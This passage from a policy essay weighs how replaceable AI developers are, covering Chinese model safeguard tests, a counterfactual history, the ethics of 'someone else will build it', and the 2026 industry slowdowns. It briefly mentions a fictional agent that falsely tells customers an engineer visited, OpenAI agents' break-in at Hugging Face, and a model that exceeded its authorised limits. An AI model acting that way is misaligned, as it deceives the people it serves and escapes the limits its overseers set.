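The tests differed between the two years, so the results don't measure a trend precisely. Still, GLM-5.2's results suggest that a smaller developer can make its models harder to hijack without the budgets of American firms. Progress among Chinese developers is uneven. The Decoder reports that British and American testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

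Part of the difference comes from openness. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models with all their public protections, including separate programs that scan requests and answers. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters, as anyone who downloads them can. The tests fairly measure what an attacker can get, but not how carefully the companies trained their models. The gap might narrow if the tests used a closed Chinese service or an open American model. Users can also remove an open model's refusals, so careful training can't fully solve the problem.

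American officials also have an interest in the outcome. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. That could be true, but it is equally hard to rule out for American models.

If American firms disappeared today, users would probably move to these Chinese models, which have weaker protection against misuse. The evidence is less useful for judging what would have happened if the firms had disappeared early on, because Chinese developers had American rivals to catch up with and limited computing power, and both may have led them to spend less on safeguards.

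### A history without the worriers

In 2025 David Manheim, who studies AI risk, imagined a history in which nobody founded a leading laboratory out of concern about AI. In that history DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, but Google, Microsoft and several Chinese laboratories still develop AI. This is almost the reverse of early removal, because it takes away the founders of those three laboratories and leaves most of the money.

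In Manheim's story, large language models appear in 2021 as a dull cloud service. Nobody pays for guardrails, because vendors regard misuse as the customer's problem. In 2025, a telephone company's AI agent learns to close complaints faster by falsely telling customers that an engineer has visited. The company apologises and adds a monitoring screen. Its competitors treat such failures as ordinary bugs, and nobody asks what a more capable system with the same flaw might do.

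Progress is slower at first, and the largest models reach roughly GPT-3.5's level of training compute only in 2025. By the time companies notice that scaling up models works, chips are much better, and within two years they have models that Manheim calls "GPT-6 level". By 2028 the imagined field has nearly caught up with a forecast of fast progress in the real one. People take safety seriously only after they have handed over much of their infrastructure.

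Manheim says that a story isn't evidence. He wrote his to challenge the idea that a world without people who worried about AI would have had more time to solve the same problems. He thinks it might have had less useful time, because nobody would have been working on them.

One reader replied that the world would probably look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader argued that the idea of thinking machines was already common in science fiction and philosophy classes, and that people were already trying to improve chatbots and game-playing programs. Manheim answered that this treats technology as predetermined. He pointed out that solar power was neglected for a couple of decades when excitement and market demand faded. He also doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field.

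The history of GPT-3 supports the reader's view on timing, since other companies were already scaling up language models. But Manheim imagines the believers gone from 2010 on, which could have meant a much longer delay. The sudden catch-up he describes also requires plenty of chips. The large firms could buy them in his scenario, but if those firms had been removed early, nobody would have paid for as many.

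The disagreement about safety is smaller. The same reader expected less attention to catastrophe and less work on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Commercial demand would probably have produced some of the methods anyway. Learning from human feedback began at universities, and in Manheim's story companies eventually sell something similar as "variance control". But customers would have had much less reason to ask whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

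The people who worried about AI may therefore have both sped it up and given earlier warning of its dangers. One way to weigh these effects is to compare preparation time, the years between the first serious public warning and the arrival of a dangerous system. Suppose that without the worriers the warning comes in 2029 and the dangerous system in 2032, and that with them the dates are 2023 and 2030. The worriers have then made the dangerous system arrive two years earlier but given the world seven years to prepare instead of three.

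These dates are invented, and extra years help only if people use them. Armstrong and colleagues published their warning about racing in 2013, seven years before GPT-3, and companies raced anyway. But testing teams, government institutes such as CAISI and the safety frameworks grew partly out of that early concern. A year of warning that leads to working institutions is probably more useful than a year of delay in which nobody notices the problem. It is much less clear that the warnings so far have done enough to offset the competition that OpenAI and its rivals set off.

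### Universities and states as developers

University models would probably have been more open. The developers of Apertus and Olmo publish their training data and code as well as the weights, so independent researchers can look for faults that a company might miss or hide. But a university that lets people download a model can't watch how they use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude ran on a system it controlled.

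Openness can help defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on some closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

A fault in an open model can also spread to systems built on it. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Chinese models are the basis for roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that even Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's national AI programme helped fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3. If small public projects had replaced the largest firms, many might have shared a few base models, so there would have been fewer independent safety decisions than developers.

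A state laboratory could in principle be the most careful developer. It doesn't need to release a product before a competitor does, it can test for longer, and it can keep dangerous model weights off the internet. But governments compete with each other too, and secrecy can also hide accidents. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

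China's current rules allow similar silence. Colville explains that they require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai listed publicly known software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took the list down and said that future findings would go to state databases. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but would probably withhold information after a major incident, as it did with COVID-19.

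A state is also harder to hold to account than a company. People harmed by a company's product can sue the company, and a regulator can fine it or order it to stop. Governments often limit lawsuits against themselves, and a government that both builds AI and regulates it has a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated reactor safety. Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first.

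Stronger enforcement powers over companies only matter if somebody uses them. Neither a university nor Google can easily ignore a court, but so far few courts or regulators have told either of them how to test a model. If states had built the first powerful systems, they might have been slower to sell them to millions of people, which would have reduced everyday misuse. But the public would also have had less chance to discover what the systems could do, and fewer ways to object.

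## How does the answer change strategies for influencing AI?

Stopping a single developer achieves less when others can easily replace it. Rivals would probably match any of today's leading developers within months, so a pause by one company matters mainly if it persuades others to slow down. Rules that bind every developer and limits on the supply of chips rely less on persuasion, because fewer substitutes are available.

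### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People who build AI often defend their work with an argument that has four steps:

1. If we don't build this system, someone else will build the same system at about the same time.
2. So our decision makes no difference to what happens.
3. An action that makes no difference is not wrong.
4. Therefore it is not wrong for us to build the system.

The claim that someone else will build it is roughly right for any one of several developers at the same level, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in early 2026. It is much less plausible for Nvidia or TSMC, or for all the largest firms together. A replacement may also take more or fewer precautions, so the decision whether to build could still matter.

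Some developers take that last point further and argue that if they would be more careful than their replacement, building the system is good, not merely harmless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends his company this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the same practices.

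Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and he considers even its best practices inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect, but the rush of investment after ChatGPT is good evidence that a successful product can speed up competitors.

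### When does an action make no difference?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, agreeing that it would be better if nobody did this research but correctly saying that someone else would otherwise take the job. Most people distrust the argument because a hired killer could say the same. But Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that it is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions only by their consequences, a view Glover defends.

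Glover begins with actions that each have only a small effect. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, each has clearly harmed somebody. Suppose instead each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit might claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

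The same reasoning applies to small delays. If each month of preparation slightly improves society's chance of coping with a dangerous system, a company that shortens the wait by a week does some harm, even though nobody could detect the effect of that week. However, the bean example applies only when the actions add up. If another bandit would take any bean the first one left, leaving it would not feed anybody. If others would fully replace a developer, we have to look at the other effects of its decision.

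Glover lists several such effects for the chemist. A chemist who refuses the job can do useful research instead, whereas a rejected applicant with fewer scruples is less likely to look for useful work. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research less respectable among colleagues. A chemist who takes the job and then campaigns against it will look like a hypocrite. One who takes it in order to work slowly will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread beyond work. Even so, Glover thinks an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer might still have more reason to accept.

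He emphasizes spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. AI developers can create a spiral by acting on the argument that others will build anyway. If ten companies all keep building because each expects the other nine to, their predictions are correct, partly because each company's building gives the others a reason to continue.

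Glover rejects answering such a company by asking what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Once we describe the company's choice fully, as building a system that others would build anyway, this test gives the same answer as considering that choice alone. A company that stops while the others carry on hasn't produced a joint pause, and it achieves something only if its decision influences them.

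But a small chance of influencing them may be enough. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) considers harms that many people cause together although no single action seems to matter. He argues that somebody's action must tip the balance, so each person should consider the chance that it will be theirs. If a company's decision has a 10% chance of setting off a joint twelve-month pause, the expected delay from that decision is 1.2 months.

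Not everyone thinks consequences settle whether an engineer should build a dangerous system. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, but not through him. On this view, an engineer can refuse even if a colleague will build the system the next day. Glover objects that people who follow this principle may keep their own consciences clear while others suffer for it. Estimates of how replaceable the engineer is can't resolve this ethical disagreement.

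### What is stopping one developer worth?

We can put these considerations into a simple estimate. Let D be the number of months by which the dangerous system arrives later if one firm stops and everyone else keeps to their plans. Let R be the extra months gained because others slow down, which is negative if they speed up. Each month lowers the chance of a disaster by m. If the chance of a disaster would be f with the firm's system and g with its replacement's, the value of stopping the firm is:

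value = m × (D + R) + (f − g)

The table uses invented numbers, with m at 0.2 percentage points a month.

| Firm | D (months) | R (months) | f | g | Reduction in the chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to replace, more careful than its replacement | 1 | −0.5 | 5% | 6% | −0.9 points |
| Easy to replace, less careful than its replacement | 1 | −0.5 | 8% | 6% | 2.1 points |
| Hard to replace, more careful than its replacement | 12 | 3 | 5% | 6% | 2.0 points |

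Stopping the careful, replaceable firm makes a disaster more likely, because half a month of extra time doesn't make up for a less careful replacement. Stopping it would be worthwhile only if others slowed down by more than four months. Stopping a careless firm is worthwhile even if the delay is very short. So being easy to replace is an excuse only for firms at least as careful as their replacements.

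The value of a month, m, depends on when it comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to study how to make models behave as intended. The estimate also leaves out what people lose by waiting, such as earlier medical treatments. For anyone who expects large benefits from AI, subtracting these losses could make m negative.

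A pause also differs from closing a firm for good because the firm keeps its staff and chips and may return to the front. The difference between f and g therefore matters less, and the main loss is whatever position the firm gives up to rivals during the pause.

### Which strategies depend on replaceability?

The table compares several ways of influencing AI with the scenarios they most resemble.

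| Strategy | Closest scenario | Works best if |
|---|---|---|
| One company's pause | One-firm removal for a few months | The company is hard to replace, or others follow it |
| Joint pause | Present removal of the whole group for a time | Developers outside the group are far behind |
| Rules for all developers in a country | Present removal of that country's fastest work | Foreign developers can't quickly take over |
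| Control of chips | One-firm removal of Nvidia or TSMC | Chip suppliers are hard to replace |
| Tax on computing power | A partial removal of the hyperscalers | Untaxed computing power is scarce |
| Breaking up a large firm | None, since its staff and chips remain | The firm's size matters in itself |
| Public laboratory | The reverse of removal, since it adds a developer | Governments can do what companies do |
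| Joining or leaving a laboratory | Removal of one person | The next candidate would act differently |

None of these choices resembles early removal, because nobody can now undo a decade of published research and investment.

### What happened when companies slowed down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is the scenario in the first row of the table of invented numbers, where a short delay is followed by a worse replacement.

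Many employees of these companies saw the same difficulty. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 of them, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone down, rather than asking their employers to pause.

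OpenAI slowed down anyway in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face. It paused part of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

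In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

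*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But their promises were much narrower. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

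Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week as the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the week after. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company decided on it without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

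Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down too, postponing the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were still moving. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Amodei may extend the delay if security is not good enough by January.

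Rivals followed to some extent, but mostly where doing so required little sacrifice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, and even that promise has been hard to keep. Zvi finds that both companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Each company decided on its own whether and when to slow its training. OpenAI's example may have contributed to Anthropic's delay, but both companies were also reacting to the same accidents and the same rapid progress, so we can't tell from the dates how much one pause influenced the other.

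A joint pause would also need a shared measure of each company's progress. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and has begun to publish its own progress on perplexity. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that agreement among all the leading developers will be difficult.

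Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, while models kept improving. A company that pauses still can't be sure that others will too.

### Would rules for American companies hand the lead to China?

Rules that cover every developer in a country solve part of this problem, because no domestic rival can take the place of a company that slows down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States might start with domestic rules rather than wait for an international agreement. Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If a company takes six months per model, the wait would stretch that to eight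 or nine months at most, and in practice to less, because the company would find other useful work to do.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers depend on American progress, so they are less likely to continue and take the lead during an American slowdown than critics of a slowdown usually assume. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed.

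This is one of the few attempts to estimate c, the time a follower saves by learning from the leader. With an observed lag of 7 months and a c of 6.5 months, Chinese developers would have needed about 13.5 months to match the same American models without help, assuming the Americans' absence wouldn't have freed up any chips for them. ChinaTalk thinks the saving is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply and hear about new methods. But the think tank had little direct evidence about distillation, and its 13-month estimate depends on past relationships between computing power and capability.

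The effect of a slowdown depends on how the government imposes it. If American companies held finished models back for six more months, their Chinese competitors would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap in public models might hardly change. Limiting the companies' computing power would reduce their lead more. But if 16 times as much computing power gives them a 13-month lead, and every doubling adds the same amount, losing half of it would shorten that lead by only about three months.

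American companies are also trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic claims, based on early evidence, that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk expects some distillers to get around these defences, particularly in programming, where customers need to see the code and the model's actions. If the defences work, American developers will be harder to replace, and the United States could slow down for longer before anyone overtakes it.

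Domestic rules could protect the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can spread the fixed costs of audits over a single family of models and small developers can't. Exempting small models would reduce this problem, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

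### Chips, taxes, break-ups and public laboratories

Controlling chips is the strategy that relies least on persuading developers, because Nvidia and TSMC are much harder to replace than any laboratory. It also supports domestic rules by slowing foreign developers that could replace domestic ones. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. However, chip controls affect everyone who needs the chips, including careful developers, and give other countries a reason to build their own.

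A tax on AI chips would have a milder effect. If buyers and manufacturers respond to prices as in the earlier example of a missing buyer, a 25% tax would cut sales by about 11%. If computing power would otherwise triple every year, that would delay its growth by only about five weeks. A tax could raise a lot of money for safety research or public computers, but it would have to be very high to slow the field by much.

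Breaking up a large firm would not remove anything AI development requires. If a court separated Google's cloud business from DeepMind, DeepMind could rent the same chips and keep the same researchers. This might lower prices or stop a cloud company from favouring its own laboratory. But it could make slowing AI development harder, because more independent developers would have to agree, and each would be easier to replace. Agreements between competitors to limit progress may already break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

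A public laboratory would add another developer, so it would not slow anyone down by itself. It would be more useful as a reserve, because a government with its own chips and experienced staff could order a company to stop without losing access to the technology, and could check what companies told it. This assumes that the state can keep up, which few public projects have managed so far. A public laboratory that did keep up might also push companies to go faster.

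### Is it an arms race?

Most of these strategies look hopeless if every country has to build powerful AI as fast as it can to protect itself. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes that they have to. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Companies and countries may be racing to build AI even though going slower would be better for each of them, just as a roomful of champions may mistakenly play chess very hard when all the prizes are for checkers.

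Grace compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city gains nothing by being first to pull in a horse full of soldiers. Grace says the distinction matters because people use the race to justify large risks to others and to give up on agreements before trying them.

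The strongest argument against slowing down alone is that holding back your own AI doesn't protect you from a rival's. A rival's AI may harm everyone if it escapes control, or let the rival dominate everyone else if it works. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump dismissed calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, who wants to slow down, also rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which shows how little trust there is to support an agreement.

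A small example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a country values coming second at −10, a disaster at −100 and an even race without a disaster at 0. Its rival is already racing, and the chance of a disaster is 10% if the rival races alone. Then:

value of holding back = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19

If both race and the chance of a disaster is p, the value of racing is −100 × p. Racing is therefore the better selfish choice for the country only if p is below 19%, which means that joining the race adds less than nine percentage points to the danger.

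How much danger a country adds by joining the race depends on whether its rival would build the same dangerous system at the same time anyway. If so, joining adds little danger and Grace's opponents are right. If the rival relies on copying the country's own models, holding back slows the rival too, and Grace's case is much stronger. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States is closer to the second situation than talk of a race implies. They don't show that it could stop altogether, because Chinese developers would still make progress, only more slowly. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires little trust between them.

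### Joining or leaving a laboratory

A person estimating the effect of taking a job has to include what the other candidate would do. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of useful safety work in a job at a laboratory and 5 elsewhere, while Ben, the next candidate, would do 9 in the job and 4 elsewhere. If Ana takes the job, the total is 10 + 4 = 14. If she declines, it is 9 + 5 = 14, so her taking the job would add nothing to the total, even though she would do 10 units of work in it. If Ben could do only 4 units in the job and 3 elsewhere, her taking it would raise the total from 9 to 13.

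Miserocchi and colleagues' study of borderline conference authors suggests that laboratories often choose between people of similar ability. But a few specialists are much harder to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?* quotes an estimate that perhaps 100 people worldwide knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Its author, a venture capitalist, argues that this scarcity gives technical staff unusual influence over what companies build and how they test it. He also admits that when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

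Besides ability, an engineer's worry about AI can also matter, depending on the job. In a job that mainly makes models more capable, a worried engineer and an unworried one may do nearly the same work, so the worried one loses little influence by declining and can do something more useful elsewhere. The difference between them could be large in a job that involves deciding whether a model is safe to release. In its 2023 review of jobs at leading AI companies, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly thought that some might be the best option for some of its readers and that others might be very harmful.

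Leaving can also affect people outside the company. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 probably did little to slow its research, but Alberto credits it with bringing safety concerns to a much wider public just before Amodei's essay. Other departures have sped up the field, such as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

A company could replace any one of the 1,386 people who signed the July statement if that person resigned, but if several hundred refused to work on a particular model, the company would have trouble finding enough experienced people in time, especially if employees elsewhere also refused. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.
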